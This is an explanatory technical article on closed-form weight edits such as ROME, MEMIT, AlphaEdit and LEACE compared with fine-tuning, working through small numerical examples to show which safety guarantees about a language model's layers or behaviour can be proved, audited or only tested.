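# Closed-form weight edits and fine-tuning: which safety guarantees can be proved or audited?

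## What are closed-form edits and fine-tuning, and what counts as a guarantee?

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the network runs. Two families of methods change the weights of a trained language model. A closed-form edit computes the change in one step with a formula. Gradient fine-tuning trains the model further in many small steps, each of which lowers a loss (a number that measures error) on chosen examples. Researchers have used closed-form edits mainly to change single facts, and more recently to make models refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is more common for both purposes.

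Because a formula produces a closed-form edit, anyone can work out some of the edit's properties on paper before running the model. Whether this makes closed-form editing safer than fine-tuning depends on what has been proved, and on whether the proof concerns a matrix, a layer or the text that reaches a user. Suppose a developer wants a chat model to stop explaining how to pick locks.

### Weights, keys and the residual stream

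A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Let W have the rows (3, 2) and (0, 1). Given the input (1, 0), W returns (3, 0); given (0, 1), it returns (2, 1). In the literature on model editing the input is the key and the output is the value, so that the matrix works like a lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading for one type of layer in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and gave each neuron its own key and value. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treated the layer's whole second matrix as a single memory, and most editing methods follow them. (The "keys" and "values" of a transformer's attention mechanism are something else.)

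Suppose a question about picking locks produces the key (1, 0) and a question about cooking produces (0, 1). Suppose also that the first output number pushes the model towards explaining and the second towards refusing. W then pushes the model to explain in both cases. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, few of which have such a clear meaning.

A transformer adds the layer's value to a running vector, the residual stream, which it keeps at each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If the stream holds (1, 2) when the lock question reaches the layer, it holds (4, 2) afterwards. Later layers read that sum and add their own outputs. What one layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it, and Elhage and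 colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A layer can therefore return exactly the value an editor wanted while the model still gives the wrong answer.

### Two ways to change a matrix

An edit adds an update, written Δ, to W. The developer wants the lock key to return (3, 4), a strong push towards refusal. An update with the rows (0, 0) and (4, 0) achieves this and leaves the cooking key's output at (2, 1). This is a rank-one update, which means it changes the output along one direction, in proportion to how far the key lies along one input direction. A question with the key (0.5, 0.5), half about locks and half about cooking, gets half the added push.

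Meng and colleagues used rank-one updates to plant false facts, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. They first find the target value to insert by gradient optimisation, which leaves the weights unchanged, so only the last step, computing the weight update, is closed-form. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) applies a rank-one update to safety. The update writes along a direction associated with refusal, and its input side is the average row of the original matrix, so it gives a small push to an average input as well as to a harmful one.

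Fine-tuning can make the same change gradually. The lower-left entry of W starts at 0 and should become 4. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from 4, and each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from the entry. The entry goes to 0.8, then 1.44, then 1.95, and reaches 3.95 after twenty steps. Real fine-tuning has no target for any single layer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as repeatedly following the gradient to make the desired text more probable, which may change every weight in the model.

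LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, restricts fine-tuning by freezing W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. If B is the column (0, 4) and A is the row (1, 0), BA is the lock edit above. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size they cite for GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and a rank-one LoRA adjusts 24,576. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough. After training, the developer can add BA to W, which gives an ordinary weight matrix.

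Proofs about edits also often use projection, an idea from linear algebra. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, the projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). Subtracting this projection from every output of W is the same as setting W's first row to zero. The layer can then no longer push towards explaining anything, including recipes.

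The null space of a set of keys consists of the input directions orthogonal to all of them. The keys (0, 1) and (0, 3) both lie along the second axis, so an update that acts only on the direction (1, 0) has no effect on them. If (1, 1) is also protected, no direction is orthogonal to all three keys, so every non-zero update affects at least one of them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines updates to the null space of keys collected from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Requiring the update to return zero on those keys is a preservation constraint.

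In practice this holds only roughly. Real keys typically use every direction at least a little, so editors get a null space by treating the least-used directions as unused (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026, *BetaEdit*). If the cooking key is really (0.1, 1), the lock edit shifts its value by 0.4. This unintended change is leakage, which *BetaEdit* measures as the total change in the layer's output over all protected keys.

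The formula and the training steps led to almost the same matrix, and a matrix has the same properties however someone found it. A guarantee describes those properties, whereas "closed-form" describes how someone found the update. *LOKI* (2026) trains by gradient steps but projects each layer's gradients onto a null space, so a trained update obeys the kind of constraint that closed-form editors use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) likewise proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, regardless of how developers produced them. A formula does save work, because one derivation covers every update it produces, whereas each unconstrained training run needs its own check.

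### Five kinds of claim

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The weakest are update claims, which describe only Δ, such as its rank, its size, or which matrices it changes. For the lock edit, an update claim would be that the developer changed one matrix by a rank-one update of size 4. This means the layer's output moves by at most four times the length of the key. It doesn't show that the model will refuse requests about locks, because the same update with its sign reversed has the same rank and size but pushes the model away from refusing.

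A layer claim concerns what one layer returns on listed keys. Here it would be that the layer returns (3, 4) on the lock key and its old values on every protected key. Because the layer is linear, it would then also keep its old outputs on all sums and multiples of the protected keys. Fang and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that the edited model's output stays unchanged on queries about preserved knowledge. This follows from the layer claim if every token of the query produces a protected key at every edited layer, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received before. But the protected keys come from a sample of facts, and users can type queries that produce other keys. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a further complication when several layers are edited. Changing one layer shifts the activations of all later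 ones, so the editor has to recompute the keys as the edit proceeds.

Distribution claims are statistical claims about the model's internal vectors over a whole population of inputs. The best-known example is linear guardedness, which *LEACE* (2023) defines as the condition that no linear predictor of a concept can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every class. For the lock edit, the claim would be that no linear predictor can detect from the model's internal vectors whether a prompt concerns lock-picking.

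This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the internal vector is a single number, equal to −1 or 1 (equally often) for lock questions and always 0 for others. Both averages are 0, so guardedness holds, yet a rule based on distance from zero separates the two perfectly. Even a cut-off at 0.5 sorts three quarters of an even mixture correctly, which guardedness does not rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that in practice the averages come from a fitting sample, and that guardedness holds on that sample but not automatically on unseen data.

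Only behaviour claims are about what the model does. For the lock edit, the claim would be that the model gives no lock-picking instructions in reply to any prompt in one stated set, and still answers the cooking questions in another. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) calls these two parts removal and preservation. In its framework, a claim specifies an output, a region of inputs and a sign, for example "this output is at most zero for every input in the region". A certificate is a proof that the region contains no counterexample. The certified radius is how far one can widen the region before the proof fails. If the edited model explains lock-picking whenever x − 0.8 is above zero, and the claim covers x from 0 to 0.6, the radius is 0.2.

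Such a claim needs an exact definition of the forbidden answer. Uddin and colleagues remove skills that can be defined exactly, such as telling whether the input contains more of one symbol than of another. Lock-picking instructions have no exact definition, since a diagram of a pin-tumbler lock might or might not count. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the same difficulty about a chatbot that should never give "harmful" advice. People disagree about edge cases of the word, and whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the model.

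The most demanding claims are persistence claims, that some other claim will still hold after later changes to the weights. For the lock edit, the refusals would have to last through any further fine-tuning of a stated kind. If later training lowers the edited entry by 3, the push towards refusal falls from 4 to 1, and every proof about the old matrix is still correct but doesn't apply to the new one. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports a case in which the success rate for 1,000 facts edited into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA fine-tuning.

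The claims are ranked by how informative they are to someone who cares about safety, and a claim at one level does not necessarily imply those above or below it. A model can refuse every lock question in a set after a huge, high-rank update that also changes its behaviour on all kinds of unrelated inputs. A modest claim about the update can also remain true after later training that makes a claim about behaviour false.

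### Proof, audit and test

One of the three ways to check a claim is to prove it, which means deriving it from stated assumptions. A proof covers every case those assumptions allow, but the assumptions may not hold in practice. For example, the null-space theorem assumes a null space, but the software supplies only an approximation. Rounding can also matter. Uddin and colleagues prove their results for exact fractions, then prove the most important ones again with a small safety margin because computers round.

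An audit here means checking a claim about an edit on the actual weights. An auditor who has both versions of the lock model can subtract one matrix from the other, compute the rank of the difference, and multiply the difference by the protected keys. If the key (0.1, 1) gives a shift of 0.4, the preservation claim is false for this model, even if the theorem holds for the ideal one. "Audit" usually has a much broader meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses "verification" for confirming one specific claim, which is closer to the sense used here.

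Auditors cannot compute the rank of an update if they can only send queries to a model and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on this kind of access, known as black-box access. Some developers of editing tools try to make the check easy. *BlockCert* (2025) produces machine-checkable certificates that record approximation errors, along with cryptographic hashes that tie each certificate to particular files. Uddin and colleagues object that its bounds, which rest on a finite set of prompts, limit how far a model's outputs move but do not establish what the new behaviour is.

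A test runs the model on a sample of inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that remark, adds that trying every input does amount to a proof when the number of inputs is finite. This is impractical for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens. Uddin and colleagues also prove that, for continuous regions of inputs, no finite deterministic test of outputs alone can certify removal. The verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which runs from 0 to 10, puts ad hoc tests at level 1, a standardised set of tests at level 2, and a sound bound on the probability of failure much higher, at level 9.

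Most of the evidence about edits nevertheless comes from tests, which usually report three scores. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, here a refusal when someone asks how to pick a lock. Generality is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the lack of change on prompts the edit should not affect, such as the cooking question. On 7,500 counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues report 100.0% efficacy and 96.4% success on paraphrases. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the score fell from 78.1% before the edits to 75.4% after.

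Papers define a successful edit differently. In that experiment, Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable of all possible outputs, so an edit that meets the first criterion can fail the second.

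## What can be proved about a single edit?

The simplest edit to analyse weakens a layer's output along one direction. Let r be a vector of length one, for instance the direction that pushes a model towards complying with a request. The edit replaces the weight matrix W with

W′ = W − a r rᵀW

where a is a number between 0 (no change) and 1 (complete removal). Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀy is the component of a vector y along r, and r rᵀy is the projection of y onto r. The edit subtracts a fixed fraction of that projection from everything the layer returns.

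For any input x, the new component along r is rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − a(rᵀr)(rᵀWx). Since r has length one, rᵀr is 1, and the new component is (1 − a) times the old one. If u is any direction orthogonal to r, then uᵀr is 0, so the subtracted term vanishes and uᵀW′x = uᵀWx. The proof holds for every x, including inputs that nobody has tested and inputs that an attacker designs.

If W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), r = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 0.5, then before the edit the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), whose component along r is 1.2. The edit subtracts (0.36, 0.48) from this output, leaving (1.64, −0.48), which halves the component along r to 0.6. The component along the orthogonal direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.6.

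A looser bound holds for any update. The change in a layer's output is at most the spectral norm of Δ times the length of the input. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In the example it is about 1.62, so an input of length one can change the output by at most that much. The input (1, 0) changes it by 0.6, and an input of length one in the direction of (1.2, 3) changes it by the full 1.62.

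A small edit to a weight matrix can still change an output by a large factor. *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (2026) describes a closed-form edit capped at a tenth of the size of the matrix it changes, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, if the matrix has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), adding 1 to the lower-right entry stays within the cap but raises the second output number for the input (0, 1) from 0.1 to 1.1. The method therefore separately tests how far the edit shifts the model's predicted probabilities. If the shift exceeds a set limit, the software restores the old weights and tries the edit again at half strength, then at a quarter.

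### What other layers can do

A layer adds its output to what is already in the residual stream. If the stream's component along r is 3 before the layer in the example, halving the layer's contribution from 1.2 to 0.6 lowers the total from 4.2 to 3.6, a drop of one seventh. Later layers can also write along r.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that projecting a direction out of the input side of one component's output matrix deletes exactly one term from what that component writes, for every input. The edit can also change what other components write. Each block of a transformer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. The MLP reads what attention writes, so an edit to attention changes the MLP's output too. Khemais derives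 that change as a linear term plus a remainder. If the MLP's curvature is bounded, the remainder grows at most with the square of the deleted term.

No comparable bound exists yet for edits to several blocks. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais splits the total effect exactly into a term for each edited block and a cross-layer remainder, but does not show that the remainder is small. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, Khemais could measure an interaction between edited layers in three of five test cases. Khemais also cites earlier evidence of the "Hydra effect", in which later layers of a language model partly compensate for a disabled attention layer.

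An editor can get a guarantee for the whole stream by projecting r out of everything that writes to it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices: the token embeddings, the positional embeddings, and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer. If the model also adds constant bias vectors, r must be projected out of those too. With a = 1, every term in the sum then has a zero component along r, so the sum does too, on every prompt.

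This works only for complete removal. Suppose one layer writes 1.2 along r and a later layer writes whatever brings the total to 2, here 0.8. If an edit halves what each layer writes, the first layer writes 0.6. The later layer would then write 1.4 to reach 2, but the edit halves this to 0.7. The total is 1.3, which is 65% of the old value rather than 50%, even though each layer meets its own bound exactly.

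Even completely removing a direction may leave some of the behaviour in place. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction associated with a particular way of derailing and deleted it from the residual stream at all 80 layers while the model ran. If it had been deleted at only one layer, later layers could have written it back. In two runs, 9 and 5 derailed completions remained.

### ROME: one new value with the least disturbance

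The projection edit weakens part of a layer's existing output. To insert a fact, an edit must make the layer return a chosen value v\* for a chosen key k\*, and should change its outputs for other keys as little as possible. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, treats this as a constrained least-squares problem.

Collect a sample of other keys as the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ changes the layer's outputs on them by ΔK. ROME chooses the Δ that makes the sum of the squared entries of ΔK as small as possible, subject to the condition Δk\* = R, where R = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. At the minimum, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

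ΔKKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ

for some column vector Λ. Write C for KKᵀ, which researchers call the (uncentred) covariance of the keys. If C has an inverse, then Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and the condition Δk\* = R fixes Λ. The result is

Δ = R(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This is a rank-one update that writes along R. Its input direction is C⁻¹k\* rather than the key itself, so the edit puts less weight on directions that the other keys use heavily. Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that training had already made W the best fit to its stored memories. That assumption is unnecessary here, because the aim is only to stay close to the layer's current outputs.

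The formula guarantees the smallest total squared disturbance on the sample of any update that puts v\* at k\*. That total is the squared length of R divided by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. The output for an individual key can still change a lot, particularly if the key is rare in the sample.

For example, in two dimensions, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The key to protect is (1, 0), the key to edit is k\* = (0.6, 0.8), and the wanted value is (0, 1), so R = (−0.6, 0.2). If the editor ignores the other keys, the smallest update that produces the wanted value is Rk\*ᵀ divided by the squared length of k\*. This matrix has rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (0.12, 0.16). Its size is 0.63, and it moves the protected key's value by 0.38.

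Now suppose the sample consists of nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. ROME's update has the rows (−0.06, −0.71) and (0.02, 0.24). The edited matrix still maps the edited key to exactly (0, 1), but its output on the protected key shifts by only 0.06. With 99 copies the shift would be 0.006. No finite number of copies brings it to zero, because ROME minimizes the sum of squared changes over the sample, and a small change on the protected key allows a smaller change on (0, 1).

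Some later summaries leave out the covariance. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give ROME's update as the smallest one that works, which is the version that moved the protected key by 0.38. They also give a batch version without covariance and say that its objective minimises "only the update error on the new facts". *CaseEdit* (2025) penalises the size of the update, whereas the original penalises disturbance to other keys. With the covariance restored, ROME and its batch version limit the damage to other keys but don't rule it out.

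ROME's optimality proof takes k\* and v\* as given, and neither is computed by a method with a guarantee. A gradient search for v\* runs for up to twenty steps of the Adam optimiser, looking for a vector that makes the new answer probable when it replaces the layer's output at the last token of the subject's name. A second term in the loss discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The proof therefore shows that the layer will return v\*, but the only evidence that v\* will make the model write "Paris" comes from the search. The search also replaces the output at a single token, whereas the edited matrix acts on every token of the prompt.

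The key for "Space Needle" depends on the words before it, so ROME sets k\* to the average of the keys over a set of short random prefixes. Leaving the prefixes out lowered the overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1. But because of the averaging, the exact equation holds at a key that perhaps no real prompt produces. If a prompt's key differs from k\* by e, the layer's output differs from v\* by the edited matrix times e.

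### MEMIT: many values and no exact constraint

ROME inserts one association at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit, let R hold the gap for each of them, and let K₀ be the keys that the layer should go on treating as before. MEMIT does not insist on the new values. It minimises the sum of two squared errors, ΔK₀ for the old keys and ΔK₁ − R for the new ones. Setting the slope to zero gives the normal equations

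Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ

and therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

Nobody has the full list of keys that a model acquired in pretraining, but the formula depends on those keys only through C₀. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ as the average of kkᵀ over a sample of inputs to the layer, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects the old facts better but makes the edit less successful on the new ones.

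For a single edit, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q is k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = diag(9, 1), q is 0.68, so the edited key gets 40% of the requested change and the layer returns (0.36, 0.88) instead of the requested (0, 1). Reducing the weight on the old keys to a tenth of its original value raises the share to 87%.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J). Gradient descent first finds a target for the residual stream at the last of these layers. Starting from the lowest layer, the method then gives each layer an equal share of the remaining distance to that target, applies the formula, and recomputes the keys. Each step is provably the best solution to its own least-squares problem. However, *DOW-KE* (2026) observes that each solution fits only its own layer's target and that nothing in the procedure enforces the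 final one. There is therefore no proof that the residual stream reaches the target found by gradient descent.

### AlphaEdit: zero disturbance on listed keys

Fang and colleagues replace MEMIT's penalty on the protected keys with the preservation constraint ΔK₀ = 0. They impose it with a projector P, a matrix that removes any component in the span of the protected keys and keeps the rest, so that PK₀ = 0. For any matrix D, the update DP then leaves the layer's outputs for those keys unchanged.

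P is computed from K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀ and has the same left null space. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x shows that the squared length of K₀ᵀx is zero, so x is orthogonal to every protected key. The converse holds because xᵀK₀ = 0 implies xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. P is therefore the projector onto the span of the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero.

The editor now looks for the update of the form DP that comes closest to the new values. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the update, and another on disturbing the keys K_p of earlier edits. The solution is

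Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. It isn't obvious that this update vanishes on K₀, since P stands in the middle of the formula with an inverse to its right. But multiply the bracket by K₀. The terms that contain P give zero and I gives K₀, so the bracket returns K₀ unchanged, and so does its inverse. That leaves ΔK₀ = RK₁ᵀPK₀ = 0. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) states the same fact as a lemma and rewrites the update with the projector on the right. Earlier edits get no such protection, because the formula only penalises changes to them.

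In the two-dimensional example, P sets the first coordinate to zero. Without the penalty on size, the smallest update that meets both requirements has the rows (0, −0.75) and (0, 0.25). It adds exactly (−0.6, 0.2) to the output for the edited key, as required, and zero to the output for the protected key. ROME's update approaches this one as the number of copies of (1, 0) in the sample grows.

Exact protection increases the size of the update from 0.63 for the unconstrained edit to 0.79. In general, the size is the length of R divided by the length of the part of the edited key that survives the projection, which is 0.8 here. If the edited key were (0.99, 0.14), the update would be about seven times as large as the unconstrained one. If the key lay entirely within the protected directions, no update could make the edit while preserving the outputs for the protected keys, since those outputs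 would already determine the layer's output for the edited key.

The edit will be weaker if the editor doesn't allow a larger update. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) presents AlphaEdit as MEMIT's update multiplied by the projector, and notes that this can limit success when the edited key overlaps heavily with the protected ones. In the example, projecting the smallest update gives the edited key only 64% of the intended change. Fang and colleagues instead solve for the best update within the null space, but their penalty on update size also weakens the edit. With the penalty as printed, the edited key in the example gets 39% of the intended change. The theorem guarantees only preservation, so an update of zero would also satisfy it.

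The constrained edit is larger, and it moves the value of the unprotected key (0, 1) by 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the unconstrained edit.

| Edit | Size of update | Share of requested change at (0.6, 0.8) | Shift at (1, 0) | Shift at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest update | 0.63 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| ROME, C = diag(9, 1) | 0.75 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| MEMIT, C₀ = diag(9, 1) | 0.30 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.30 |
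| Null space, no size penalty | 0.79 | 100% | 0 | 0.79 |
| AlphaEdit with size penalty | 0.31 | 39% | 0 | 0.31 |

### From one layer to the whole model

The results so far concern the output of a single matrix. Under a strict condition, exact preservation at the edited layers also preserves the output of the whole model.

Suppose an edit adds updates to the output matrices of some MLPs and changes nothing else. If each layer's update is zero on every key that the original model computes in that layer, at every token of a prompt, then the edited model gives exactly the same next-token probabilities as the original on that prompt.

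The proof proceeds layer by layer. Both models start from the same embeddings. Suppose their residual streams match at every token entering a given layer. Attention and the first MLP matrix are the same in both models, so both compute the same keys. For each key k, the edited matrix returns (W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk = Wk. The streams therefore also match leaving the layer, and the same argument applies to the next one. The final step after the last layer is unedited, so identical streams produce identical probabilities.

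This is the strongest true reading of AlphaEdit's theorem, and it is a claim about behaviour. For prompts that meet the condition, the model's next-token prediction is unchanged, regardless of how many layers the editor changed or how large the updates are. The guarantee covers only the next token. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token produces its own keys. To preserve the probability of a whole reply, the updates must also vanish on those keys.

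### What the theorem needs

The null space has to be exact, and in real models it hardly ever is. The edited layers of GPT-2 XL take inputs of 6,400 dimensions, far fewer than AlphaEdit's 100,000 keys. *FedAlphaEdit* describes K₀K₀ᵀ as full-rank in practice, so only the zero update would satisfy the constraint exactly. AlphaEdit therefore treats every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. *FisherEdit* (2026) likewise describes the projector as applying a threshold above which a direction counts as occupied.

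A weaker bound still holds under the approximation. Since the update acts only on directions whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01, the total squared disturbance of the protected keys is at most 0.01 times the squared size of the update. If the software computes the eigenvalues from the average of kkᵀ rather than the sum, the same limit applies to the average squared disturbance per key, and the total can be 100,000 times as large. Liu and colleagues measured nonzero leakage that grew as edits accumulated (discussed in a later section).

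The theorem currently has no useful approximate version for the model's output. Its proof requires the two streams to be identical at each layer, and once they differ slightly, later layers can enlarge the difference. In *Cross-Layer Interaction*, Khemais notes that there is no general limit on how much attention can amplify a change in its input. Khemais derives a local limit for one attention head and finds no violations at twelve sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais has not verified a bound that chains these limits through many layers, and expects it to be loose.

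The protected keys must also include the key at every token position. A prompt of twenty tokens sends twenty keys through each edited matrix, and attention can carry a change at one token to all later ones. In the example, a prompt whose tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0) keeps exactly the same output. If a third token has the key (1, 0.1), that token's value changes by 0.08 and the theorem no longer applies to the prompt.

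*X-Edit* (2026), a null-space method for medical image models, takes its protected keys only from the [CLS] token, which gathers information about the whole image, at the one layer it edits. The tokens for individual image patches pass through the same matrix, and if attention layers follow, they can carry changes in the patch tokens back to the [CLS] token. *X-Edit* concludes that its constraint strictly guarantees preserved knowledge, but the guarantee would extend to the model's answer only if nothing after the edited layer used the patch tokens.

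Last, the sample must cover whatever the developer wants to preserve. Fang and colleagues say they encode K₀ from Wikipedia facts, which are randomly chosen subject–relation–object triplets, and they cite the MEMIT paper for this practice. For ROME's covariance, Meng and colleagues ran whole Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from their tokens, whether or not those tokens were part of a subject's name. The difference matters for the theorem because one key per triplet would leave out most of the tokens in a sentence that states the fact. Keys from running text cover more kinds of token, but they still come from an encyclopaedia. A developer who wants a chat model to keep refusing dangerous requests would need keys from such requests, including the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

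Suresh and Hariharan make the related point that the guarantee holds only for a fixed snapshot of knowledge and assumes the editor has found the right token and module. In their reproduction on Llama 3 8B, the specificity score fell from 89.5% to 69.0% over 2,000 edits.

Collecting more keys extends the protection but leaves less room for the edit. Each protected key that is not a linear combination of the others removes one dimension from the null space, and in GPT-2 XL 6,400 such keys would leave none. Well before that, the part of the edited key that lies in the null space may be so short that the edit has to be very large or very weak. A developer can therefore protect a narrow set of prompts exactly or a broad set approximately, and the whole-model theorem applies only to the narrow set.

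## Can an edit be proved to remove a concept?

Deleting a direction guarantees that a layer's output has no component along it, but that direction may not hold everything the model represents about lock-picking. LEACE, the closed-form method behind the definition of linear guardedness, starts from labelled examples instead of a chosen direction, and its guarantee covers all linear predictors.

### Why equal averages defeat linear predictors

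Let X be the model's internal vector for a prompt, and let Z be 1 if the prompt concerns lock-picking and 0 if not. Recall that linear guardedness, which covers all convex losses, holds exactly when the average of X is the same for both classes. *LEACE* proves that two further conditions are equivalent to it:

- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear function of X has the same average for both classes.

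Equal class averages imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor outputs b + Mx. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. That average prediction is b + M times the class's average vector, so it is the same for both classes. The predictor therefore does no better than always guessing that value.

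For the converse, suppose the best constant guess is optimal under the logistic loss. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the predictor's weights is then zero at that guess. For two classes, that slope is minus the covariance of X and Z, so the covariance is zero. The covariance also equals the share of lock questions times the difference between their average vector and the overall average, so it is zero exactly when those two averages are equal.

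### The smallest eraser

An affine eraser replaces X with AX + b. If G is the matrix of covariances between X and the class labels, the erased vector's covariance with the labels is AG. The eraser therefore guarantees guardedness exactly when AG = 0, which means the null space of A contains every column of G. With two classes, the columns of G all lie along the direction that joins the two class averages.

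Setting A to zero would meet the condition by deleting everything. LEACE instead chooses the eraser that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − S⁺QS(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. The matrix S "whitens" the data, removing correlations between components and giving every direction a variance of one. Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels after whitening. S⁺ converts the result back to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts only that result. This minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product, so the editor doesn't have to choose a norm.

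Whitening matters when features overlap. Suppose the first component of the vector is a, which is 1 for long prompts and −1 for short ones. The second is a + z, where z is 1 for lock questions and −1 for others, and prompt length is independent of topic. Only the second component correlates with the topic, so setting it to zero guards the concept, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second component with a copy of the first, giving (a, a). The mean squared change is then only 1, because this edit keeps the information about length.

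The guarantee depends only on AG = 0, so an eraser trained by gradient descent also has it if it meets this condition. RLACE, which finds its projection by gradient-based training, came close to LEACE in a test of erasing gender information from BERT, an older language model, but LEACE was about a hundred times as fast.

### Folding the eraser into a weight matrix

An eraser operates on vectors, but an editor can build it into the next layer's weights. If the eraser maps x to Ax + b and the next layer computes Vx + c, the combined result is V(Ax + b) + c = (VA)x + (Vb + c). The editor can replace V with VA and c with Vb + c, adding a bias if the layer has none. For a two-class concept, the weight change V(A − I) has rank at most one.

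This fails if a normalisation layer stands between the eraser and V. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own length, which no fixed matrix can do. The editor could still fold the eraser into the earlier matrices that produced the vector, but normalisation may then undo guardedness. Suppose half the lock questions have the vector (2, 1) and half have (0, 1), while all other questions have (1, 1). Both groups average (1, 1). After each vector is divided by its length, the averages are about (0.45, 0.72) and (0.71, 0.71), so a linear predictor can again beat a constant guess.

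The experiments in *LEACE* avoid the problem by erasing the concept just after each normalisation. This removes it only from the normalised copy that a transformer block reads. The residual stream bypasses the block and can still carry the concept.

### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the original model may not work together. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the erased vectors through to the next layer and repeats.

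The experiment removed information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models. It used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and as many again to test them. The results are compared with those from deleting a random subspace of the same rank and from SAL, an eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Losses are in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

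| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Guessing by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion did almost no harm, which suggests that the models rely heavily on linear information about part of speech. Even a provably minimal edit can be very destructive. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. Part of speech is an unusually broad concept, and *LEACE* leaves narrower concepts and tests of behaviour to future work.

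### What a nonlinear reader can recover

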